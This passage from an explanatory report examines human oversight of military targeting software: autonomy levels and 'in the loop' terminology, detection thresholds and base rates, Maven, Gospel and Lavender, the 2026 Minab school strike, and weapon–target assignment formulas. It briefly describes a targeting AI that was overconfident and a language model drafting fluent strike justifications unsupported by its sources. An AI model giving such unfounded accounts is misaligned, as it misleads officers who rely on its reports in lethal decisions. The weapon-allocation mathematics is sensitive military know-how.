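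Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to select an action. The pattern was much stronger in these experiments, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The team suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a working knowledge of the situation, and lose it when a machine chooses for them. It found no middle degree of automation that avoided the trade-off, and advised that people who may have to take over should keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions.

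The −0.90 is tentative because the team looked for this boundary after seeing the main results, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. All the coefficients measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far they moved. Most participants were students, although results from the three experiments with experts, which simulated drone control, air traffic control and flying, did not stand out from the rest.

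It is also unclear how closely a laboratory breakdown resembles the failure that matters most in targeting. The participants knew that the automation had stopped, whereas an officer shown a wrong nomination has a program that seems to be working. The meta-analysis put mistakes of this kind, in which people followed bad advice, in its situation awareness category, where the evidence was mixed. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Later experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, test that failure more directly.

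Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this line of research can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so researchers should study real settings and derive design principles from what they find. A wartime headquarters is surely closer to their complex systems than to a student's simulated control task. Kaber made a similar criticism, and Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that the trade-off model can be adjusted to make it more useful to designers. Wickens co-wrote both the four-stage model and the meta-analysis, so his defence is not independent. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test what happens when a targeting system fails, but it is not a sound basis for estimating how badly staff would then perform.

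### Objections to levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. The board advises the Secretary of Defense, and its task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, so its objection did not come from caution. The task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and judged them counterproductive because they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. They also implied that designers could build a vehicle to run at one level for a whole mission.

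The board observed that, in practice, a system can be at several levels at once, because some functions need a person while others do not. A drone may follow its route and return to base automatically if it loses contact, while its crew makes every decision about the camera and the weapon. A single number therefore cannot describe the automation of a whole aircraft. This problem affects the four-stage model less, because it already gives a system several ratings, but even that model has to be applied separately to flying and to striking.

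The allocation can also change during a mission. *What to Automate* blames many failures of automation on designers who fix its type and level in advance. One answer is adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces its origins and describes methods for judging an operator's state, which such a system could use to decide when to take over. A profile of an adaptive system would need a separate column for each condition. It would also have to show who can change the allocation, because a machine that relieves a tired officer of work may also take over the decision the officer was assigned to make.

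The board proposed examining which functions the computer performs for each rank of user, from the sensor operator to the mission commander; how that division changes over the mission; and what each design gives up in return for its benefits. Software tuned to give the best answer in expected situations may be brittle, failing abruptly in unexpected ones. The board warned that designers who make such trades without noticing can cause avoidable collateral damage and failures that others then blame on human error. Designers can ask better questions with this framework than with a ten-point scale, but it is harder to use for comparing two systems because it produces no ranking.

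In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued that people and machines working on the same job are interdependent, and that a more capable machine usually needs more coordination with people. They rejected the assumption that autonomy is a quantity, and that work moves from person to machine as it increases. In their view, designers should ask what information people and machines need about each other, and how each can influence the other's actions.

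Two target-nomination programs that wait for an officer's approval are both at level 5, even if they give the officer different information. One might display only a map position and a score, while the other displays the images it used, lists the explanations it rejected and lets the officer ask for another sensor pass. The officer can question the second program's conclusion but can only accept or refuse the first one's. The levels don't capture this difference, but they do capture whether a program may go ahead without an answer, which a designer concerned with interdependence would still have to decide.

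### Objections to the loop terms

The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop have the same faults as a ten-level scale, but fewer levels. Another fault is that people can include different steps in the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that calculates its own course to the target. The human is out of the loop if it contains only that calculation, but in the loop if it also includes the pilot's decision to release the missile at that target.

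In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) makes the same point with adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets the system and steers the car is in the loop of driving, but is only on the loop that keeps the distance to the car ahead. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, adds that the terms set no standard for what the person contributes. Someone who understands the evidence and can change the outcome counts as in the loop, and so does someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. He also mentions a US Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Its operators have so little time to authorise fire that some writers regard them as out of the loop.

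He also objects that the terms direct attention to the system's operator and away from the people who designed and tested it. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The US Navy's first report blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The case did not involve targeting, but it shows how a person can be fully in the loop and still lose control because of decisions others made years before.

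The terms can be too reassuring in another way. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, argues that a person on the loop of an active system will almost certainly be unable to pause, question and stop it as Petrov did with the false missile warning. This prediction would hold for a system that finishes its attack before the supervisor has understood the alert, but not for a slow system with a clear display and a working stop control.

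Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes dropping all three terms for autonomous weapons. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on the subject. In his view, talk of a loop falsely suggests that someone oversees a weapon continuously until it strikes, which is not true even of many conventional weapons. He imagines a missile that a person launches into an area without communications, where it uses image-recognition software to look for a target and nobody can overrule it. He compares it to existing radar-guided missiles and considers the difference to be a smarter seeker. He would speak instead of human judgement, meaning an informed and accountable decision before force is used. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where the US has a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" and he finds the phrase awkward but defensible.

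The existing usage is confused. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a human in the loop for lethal decisions as current Pentagon policy, while Horowitz says that the directive contains no such requirement and that its drafters left the phrase out on purpose. But his comparison with older missiles overlooks a difference in what the person approves, even though nobody supervises either weapon after launch. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile at an aircraft already on the radar has chosen the target. If the new missile searches an area and finds its own target, the person who launched it has approved a search and may not know what it will hit.

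"Human judgement" also covers a wide range of arrangements. Horowitz describes a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends against enemy bombers and that fires once it has identified them. This satisfies his standard because the commander authorised the mission. A rule that the commander approve every shot would also satisfy it. A buyer, a tester or a legal adviser needs to know which of the two applies, but cannot learn this from the phrase.

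### The case for keeping them

DiNapoli, who wants to replace the loop with a standard of meaningful human control, acknowledges that the loop's supporters think it makes regulation possible. Design work illustrates their case most clearly. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses*, use the three loop terms as options for command systems that must respond to very fast weapons. They consider a human in the loop mandatory during testing, training and early use, and suggest a human on the loop as a precautionary step before any further autonomy.

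Under "management by consent", the machine waits for a person to agree. Under "management by exception", it proceeds unless a person objects. Cowen and Williams prefer consent where time allows, because it keeps the operator engaged. The distinction matters most when people cannot keep up. If a system proposes 100 strikes in an hour and an officer can review only 80, the other 20 do not happen under consent but go ahead unreviewed under exception. For a ship under missile attack, failing to fire 20 shots could be fatal. For a force striking vehicles on a public road, 20 unreviewed strikes could kill many civilians. A rule that required only human judgement would not settle which method to use.

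But Cowen and Williams also illustrate the critics' complaint. They define a human in the loop as a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, and a human on the loop as one who controls only its planning. By that definition, the operator of a defence gun with a stop control could be in the loop, although most writers would describe that operator as on the loop. Two engineers who agreed to build a system with a human on the loop could therefore build different systems.

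*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) keeps the idea of a loop and uses it to look for where human involvement erodes as software becomes more autonomous. Finding those points requires more than a label for the whole system. In the truck case, a useful description would name the decision, what the person sees before making it, how long they have, what happens if they don't answer, and how late someone can call off the strike. The loop terms cover only part of this, mainly whether the machine must wait for approval. For Horowitz's missile, the full description would say that a person consented to the launch but did not approve the particular target and could not stop the missile afterwards.

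## How machines recognise and nominate targets

An officer can approve or refuse only the targets that appear on screen, and software now helps choose many of them. A program that nominates targets from images typically detects an object, classifies it, links several sightings into a track, combines the track with data from other sources and scores the result. If the score passes a threshold, the program adds the object to a list. Analysts used to do all of this work, and they still do much of it.

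### From sensor to list

Analysts detect objects by searching images or watching hours of video. The program that automates this task is usually a neural network, which engineers train by using labelled examples to adjust its internal numbers. It draws a box around each part of an image that resembles those examples. Testers commonly count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

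Poor images are the most obvious cause of failure. A 12-metre truck is 24 pixels long in a satellite image whose pixels each cover 50 centimetres of ground. At 3 metres per pixel, it is only four pixels long and looks like any other truck. Dust, shadow and camouflage nets remove more detail. Radar can produce images through cloud, but these look so unlike photographs that a network needs separate training on them.

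Classification means deciding what the object is, which imagery analysts learn to do from reference pictures and long practice. The network computes a raw number *z* for each category it knows, and a standard formula turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

If a network is trained to recognise only launchers, cranes and wrecks, and its scores for the truck are 3, 1 and 0, these convert to shares of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The shares always total 100 per cent, whatever the picture contains, so a milk tanker would also be divided among launcher, crane and wreck. An analyst can say that they don't know what an object is, but the network can't reject unfamiliar objects unless its designers have added a way to do so.

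A decoy such as an inflatable launcher can fool an image-recognition network by reproducing the outline that the network learned to associate with real launchers. It may fool an analyst too, but the analyst can become suspicious after noticing that the launcher has not moved for a month and has left no tyre marks. A program that classifies one image at a time cannot take that history into account.

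Conditions absent from the training examples cause a failure that is harder to notice. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes an experimental American program that had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant by one sensor. Testers then gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, gave few details, and the program is old by the standards of the field. Other networks can make the same error, because a network's confidence comes from the same training as its answer, and unfamiliar images can make both wrong.

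Operators sometimes notice when an algorithm's performance drops. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army developed its Maven targeting software, Probasco (2024) describes soldiers who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved it. The soldiers were on an exercise with the engineers close at hand, which made the repair much easier than it would be in a war.

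An analyst tracks the truck by watching it, while software has to match each vehicle in one frame to the same vehicle in the next. The software predicts each object's next position from its speed and direction, then matches new sightings to the predictions. This method fails when something blocks the view. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so if trees hide it for that long, any similar truck within 500 metres of where it disappeared could be the same one. If the software picks the wrong truck, it transfers the "launcher" label and the recorded history to a vehicle that may be carrying civilian cargo.

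The next step is to combine the track with other information about the same place, such as radio intercepts, phone locations, informants' reports and a database of known sites. Analysts who did this by reading the files could check each record's age and source. Software can match far more records, but it will treat a ten-year-old entry like one from last week unless its designers program it to account for dates. It can also count the same evidence twice. If two reports repeat one informant's story and the program treats them as independent, the confidence it calculates will be too high.

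The program then reduces the evidence to a score, which replaces an analyst's statement of how sure they are. The score may stand for the probability that the object is a launcher, the value of destroying it, or a mixture of the two, and a user who sees 0.8 needs to know which. A probability score is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the objects that score 0.8 are what the label says. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that networks of the time were often overconfident. Dividing every *z* by one well-chosen number before applying the formula above corrected most of this, but the correction relies on test examples that resemble what the network will later process.

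The program lists objects that score above a threshold, taking over the senior analyst's job of deciding what is worth passing on. An entry may include the label without the uncertainty, so that "84 per cent launcher, possibly a crane" becomes "launcher". Entries also go out of date as trucks drive away and buildings change use, so someone has to keep checking them.

### When most alarms are false

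Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and a detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It will flag 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so about 85 per cent of its alarms will be false.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
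|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged vehicles, only 90 are launchers, about 15 per cent. The small error rate applies to a very large group, and the high success rate applies to a small one. In general, if *b* is the share of launchers among all vehicles (the base rate), *h* the share of launchers that the detector finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

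share of flags that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A manufacturer's test results can therefore be accurate and still mislead a buyer about how a detector will perform in use. If half the vehicles in a test are launchers, about 95 per cent of the same detector's flags will be correct. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, 15 per cent of its flags will be correct.

A second look helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Suppose another sensor with the same error rates examines the 585 flagged vehicles. It flags 81 of the 90 launchers and about 25 of the 495 other vehicles, so 76 per cent of the vehicles that pass both tests are launchers. If both sensors mistake the same kind of crane for a launcher, most of those cranes will pass both tests and the improvement will be smaller.

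The operator can also change the threshold. The second row of this table repeats the example, and the other rows show invented but plausible results for the same detector at other thresholds. The last column assumes an analyst spends five minutes checking each flag.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 1,485 | 6% | 132 |
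| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 49 |
| High | 70 | 99 | 41% | 14 |
| Very high | 40 | 10 | 80% | 4 |

The detector is equally good in all four rows. Going from the middle setting to the high one removes 396 false alarms but makes the detector miss 20 more launchers, so the person who makes that change accepts one more missed launcher for about every 20 false alarms removed. Whether this is a good exchange depends on what a launcher can do and on what happens to a vehicle after the program flags it.

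The reasoning can be made exact. Let *M* be the cost of missing a launcher, *W* the cost of a wrong flag, and *p* the calibrated probability that a vehicle is a launcher. Flagging it has the lower expected cost if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a miss and a wrong flag are equally bad, the threshold for flagging an object as a target should be 0.5. If a miss is nine times worse, it should be 0.1, and if a wrong flag is nine times worse, 0.9. Engineers can estimate from images the probability that an object is a target, but deciding how bad each mistake is requires judgements about lives and military advantage. Choosing the threshold is therefore a policy decision, even when a technician sets it.

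A threshold that is reasonable for one use can also be reckless for another. If a flag only makes an analyst look again, a wrong one wastes five minutes and a low threshold makes sense. If staff begin to treat flags as targets, *W* becomes the death of whoever is in the vehicle, and the same threshold is too low even though the software hasn't changed.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system further in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers and engineers practised finding, selecting and firing at targets. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets.

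Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classes Maven as decision support. Maven draws data from military and commercial sensors, and computer-vision algorithms highlight images for analysts to review. It then passes the analysts' strike requests through the chain of command to a firing unit, and stores the damage assessments afterwards. Users can add sensors and algorithms that the original designers did not plan for. Maven covers much of the targeting cycle as well as the identification and listing of targets, and some of the time it saves comes from passing files along faster. Before Maven, staff collected data, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand.

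Her most quoted finding is that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000 staff.

The comparison has several limits. The 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who hid and moved, while the corps worked in exercises. The two headcounts may also not cover the same work, since the 20 people are only those in the cell, who relied on satellites that others operated and on software from at least 21 companies. "Performance" here seems to mean speed and staffing, since the general who championed the project judged it by the efficiency of targeting. It does not measure how many of the chosen targets were correct, and mistakes about practice targets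 could not kill people nearby. Probasco's evidence comes from interviews, many of them with people who had built or used the system, and from one exercise that her team attended. This evidence supports the claim that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show that 20 people with Maven identify targets as reliably as the larger staff did.

Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a single cell of 20 people shared these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be ample time to dismiss an obvious tractor, but it would not be enough to discover that a building had changed its use.

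Maven has since spread well beyond the corps. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes it as a cornerstone of the US military that fuses more than 150 data inputs. In spring 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a programme of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). That status generally gives a system its own place in the defence budget.

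Maven has reportedly used a language model as well as image algorithms. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Maven ran Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, during the 2026 war with Iran, and the system helped to generate and prioritise targets. The article cites no source for this and does not distinguish Claude's role from that of the rest of Maven. A language model could summarise intelligence reports, compare them with a commander's guidance and draft the case for ranking one site above another. This is more the work of targeting officers than of imagery analysts. The typical failure is also different from a false alarm in an image. A language model can write a fluent justification that none of the underlying reports supports, and a reader can catch this only by checking those reports.

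### The Gospel and Lavender

Public knowledge of Israel's use of such software in Gaza comes largely from the journalist Yuval Abraham. His article *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, describes the Gospel, a program that recommends buildings and other structures for attack. *"Lavender"* (2024) describes another program, which marks people. His main sources were unnamed members of Israel's intelligence services, seven for the first article and six for the second.

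In 2023 the Israeli military said that its Gospel system extracts intelligence quickly and automatically and gives an analyst a recommendation, with the aim that the recommendation and the analyst's own identification match completely. Such a match is evidence of accuracy only if the analyst judges before seeing the recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, had earlier said in an interview that the military once produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that a new machine produced 100 a day in the fighting of May 2021. Abraham's sources do not dispute the speed, but they complain that quantity mattered more than quality and that the person who checked each target did not need to spend long on it.

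According to Abraham, Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members and looked for similar features in others, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people. One source told Abraham that the total kept changing because it depended on the threshold officers set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When they lowered it, the program began to return police officers and civil defence workers. The threshold problem also applies to people, and it was harder here because the definition of an operative was itself uncertain.

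The sources also said that officers had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then approved wide use of the list. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, so the program could have classified almost every non-militant correctly and still listed thousands of them. The check measured how often a listed person met the officers' own definition of a member, but not how many members the program missed or whether the law allowed the force to attack each person listed.

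The time reviewers took is the most contested detail. One unnamed officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one reviewer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. His account concerns junior suspects early in the war, so it does not cover every strike or the buildings nominated by the Gospel.

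The military rejected the whole account of Lavender and said it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions. The reply describes what the rules require but gives no review times.

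Other reporting has made the denial harder to accept fully. In April 2024 *The Guardian* reported on a 2023 lecture by a colonel who led data science in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that started with known members of a group, calculated features of the people close to them, ranked the results and set a threshold. That is a prediction about people, whatever the software is called. He also said that humans made the decisions. In December 2024 Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the *Washington Post* that the military at first wanted two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war started. A soldier she interviewed said that some poorly trained personnel attacked without any. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and had reduced civilian harm.

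Lavender's existence is therefore not in dispute, and there is good evidence that Israeli intelligence used a tool of this type to rank people. The figures of 37,000 names, 90 per cent and 20 seconds come from unnamed officers. No outside body has checked these figures, or the military's claim about accuracy, against the military's records.

### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation told the newspaper that the demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Preparing a list of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

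The article in War on the Rocks divides the day by the number of strikes and concludes that each targeting decision had about 86 seconds. This assumes that people made the decisions one after another on that day. Twenty teams working in parallel at the same overall rate would have had almost 29 minutes per decision. Staff had also begun choosing the opening targets before 28 February, and fixed sites such as naval bases can stay on a list for years. The number of strikes in a day is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a particular target. The officials' account of compressed preparation is better evidence of haste, though they did not say how long reviewers had.

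At the same error rate, more strikes lead to more mistakes, even if every reviewer has enough time. If 1 per cent of the entries on a target list are out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 of them can expect to hit ten wrong sites, however accurate its missiles are.

### The school in Minab

US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, that morning, among other sites. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that was once part of the base. Amnesty International concluded that an air strike had hit the school, based on video, satellite images and three independent sources with direct information. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a campaigning site's detailed account of a United Nations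 report. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. But officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the strike was American.

The published death tolls differ, mostly because the early ones were higher. In March, Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 dead, which nobody had independently confirmed, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers. In early April, the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156, which DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, itemises as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven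 parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The UN investigators count at least 156. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and the accounts do not explain why this is three more than the 120 students in DeCamp's list. All the later counts are consistent with more than 150 dead, at least 120 of them children, but they still depend heavily on Iranian officials.

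The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied images and munitions. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. The missiles hit twice, a short time apart, and the second explosion struck the upper floor, where children had gone after the first.

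According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the investigators said murals, school signs and play areas identified the building, and anyone could have found out about them before the attack. They concluded that the US failure to update its records and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. They found that US forces were reckless, meaning that they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. Iran's allegation, repeated in Tehran Times' *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels*, goes further and calls the attack an act of terror against civilians. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work, and the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside body's report. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that the school served the children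 of Guard naval personnel and accused Iran of using civilians as shields. The UN investigators found no evidence of military use.

The error came from a record that nobody had corrected. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News, which cited an earlier *New York Times* account of the preliminary inquiry. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. In 2019 a US analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The site was still labelled a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

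The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the UN report, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. The Pentagon officials' published account focuses instead on the building's old classification. Both could be true, but they would be different mistakes. Intelligence about a person's whereabouts has to be confirmed close to the time of the strike, whereas somebody could have corrected the building's entry at any time in the previous nine years.

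How far AI contributed is less certain. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The newspaper could not establish why they expected this. The officials spoke anonymously about an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. Later articles that blame over-reliance on AI mostly repeat Bloomberg's reporting of the same inquiry, so they are not independent confirmation. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

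People had labelled the site a base years earlier, when the label may well have been correct. No published finding shows that an image-recognition program mistook the school for a base, or that a language model proposed it as a target. The allegation is that software quickly passed along this old human judgement and many others, while staff assumed that it was also checking them. The officials gave other causes as well. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut civilian-harm reduction teams by roughly 90 per cent, leaving one person of ten at Central Command, and none of these specialists reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

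The Pentagon's own report might settle some of this. Officials described it as nearly complete for months, but in October 2026 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel its release, and the House version would require that it go to the armed services committee.

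A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since changed Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify it, and that this has already caught some anomalies. The software can compare only the records it can access. The analyst's remarks from 2019 would have been useful, but they were in a system that did not feed the targeting database.

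## How software matches weapons to targets

Once staff have a list of targets, they must decide what to send at each one. This is part of capabilities analysis in the targeting cycle and of the fourth step of the kill chain. An officer can match two aircraft to two targets on paper, but hundreds of weapons and targets produce far too many combinations to check by hand. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have treated this task, which they call weapon–target assignment, as an optimisation problem, meaning a search for the choice that gives a formula its lowest or highest value. It is a clear example of the "decide" stage written as mathematics, because every consideration that affects the choice has to appear in the formula as a number or a rule.

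### The standard formula

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the usual version. The software looks for the plan that minimises

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

while keeping Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Nᵢ for every type of weapon.

- *j* numbers the targets and *i* the types of weapon.
- Vⱼ is the value that planners give to target *j*.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type *i* destroys target *j*, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives it.
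- xᵢⱼ is the number of type *i* weapons that the plan sends at target *j*. It must be a whole number, zero or more.
- Nᵢ is the number of type *i* weapons available.

The symbol Π means multiplying the survival probabilities for all the weapons sent at one target, and Σ means adding up the results. The total is the target value that would survive the attack, on average.

Suppose target A is a missile launcher in open country, worth 10, and target B is a command post on a residential street, worth 6. The force has two weapons. Weapon 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 against A and 0.7 against B. Weapon 2 succeeds with probability 0.6 against A and 0.2 against B. If the force uses both weapons, it has four possible plans.

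| Plan | Value left at A | Value left at B | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 1 at A, 2 at B | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 at B, 2 at A | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Both at B | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.44 | 11.44 |

The best plan sends weapon 1 at B and weapon 2 at A. A greedy rule instead makes whichever single assignment removes the most value, then repeats this with what remains. Here it starts as many people would, by sending the best weapon at the most valuable target. Weapon 1 removes 8 from A, more than any other first assignment, but it is the only weapon that works well against B and can no longer be used there. Weapon 2 then removes 1.2 from either target, leaving 6.8.

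### Finding the best plan

A computer can easily check every plan when there are only four. But with 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than three billion years.

Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would yield fast methods for all of them. In *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, Hosein and Athans (1990) take the result to mean that the computing time of any optimal method grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which most mathematicians expect but nobody has proved. The result concerns the hardest cases, so some methods may still be quick on many ordinary ones. *How Best to Handle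 a Dicey Situation* (2014) describes a method that gets as close to the best plan as the user wants, in manageable time, if the number of targets is fixed.

Exact methods are guaranteed to find the best plan without examining every plan. A common method, branch and bound, divides the plans into groups and calculates a limit on how good any plan in a group could be. If that limit is worse than a plan already found, the program discards the whole group. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no earlier exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. On a desktop computer of the time, their method solved a case with 40 of each in 51 seconds and one with 80 of each in about 16 hours.

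Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours, and a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, still call exact methods impractical for large real-world scenarios because computing time grows exponentially. That is true in the worst case, but Bertsimas and Paskov's results make it too broad a claim about the standard problem. Real planning can add complications that the standard problem leaves out, such as several aims at once.

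Heuristic methods give up the guarantee of finding the best plan in exchange for speed. One is the greedy rule, which finds the best plan if all the weapons are identical but fails in the example because they differ. Ahuja and colleagues start from a reasonable plan and exchange weapons among targets until no exchange improves it. If the greedy rule has sent weapon 1 at A and weapon 2 at B, a single swap produces the best plan. Their program handled 200 weapons and 200 targets in about a second and came within 0.001 per cent of the best possible result.

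Mammadov and colleagues consider weapons on separate platforms, with no central computer and unreliable communications. Each platform calculates how much value its own weapons would remove and bids for targets accordingly, and the platforms exchange messages to settle conflicting bids. The design keeps messages to a minimum because an enemy can locate a platform by its radio signals. It also makes it harder to find a point for a human check, since no headquarters has the complete plan before the platforms agree on it.

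### Firing in stages

The formula assumes that the force fires all its weapons at once. In the dynamic version of the problem, the force fires some weapons, looks at the result, then decides what to do with the rest. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) reviews methods for this, most of which work backwards from the last shot. The program finds the best final move for each possible state of the targets, then uses those results to choose the move before it.

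In the example, the best opening is to fire weapon 2 at A and wait. If A is destroyed, which happens 60 per cent of the time, weapon 1 goes to B and leaves 1.8 on average. If A survives, weapon 1 also goes to A, which leaves an average of 2 there and the full 6 at B. The expected total is

0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.28

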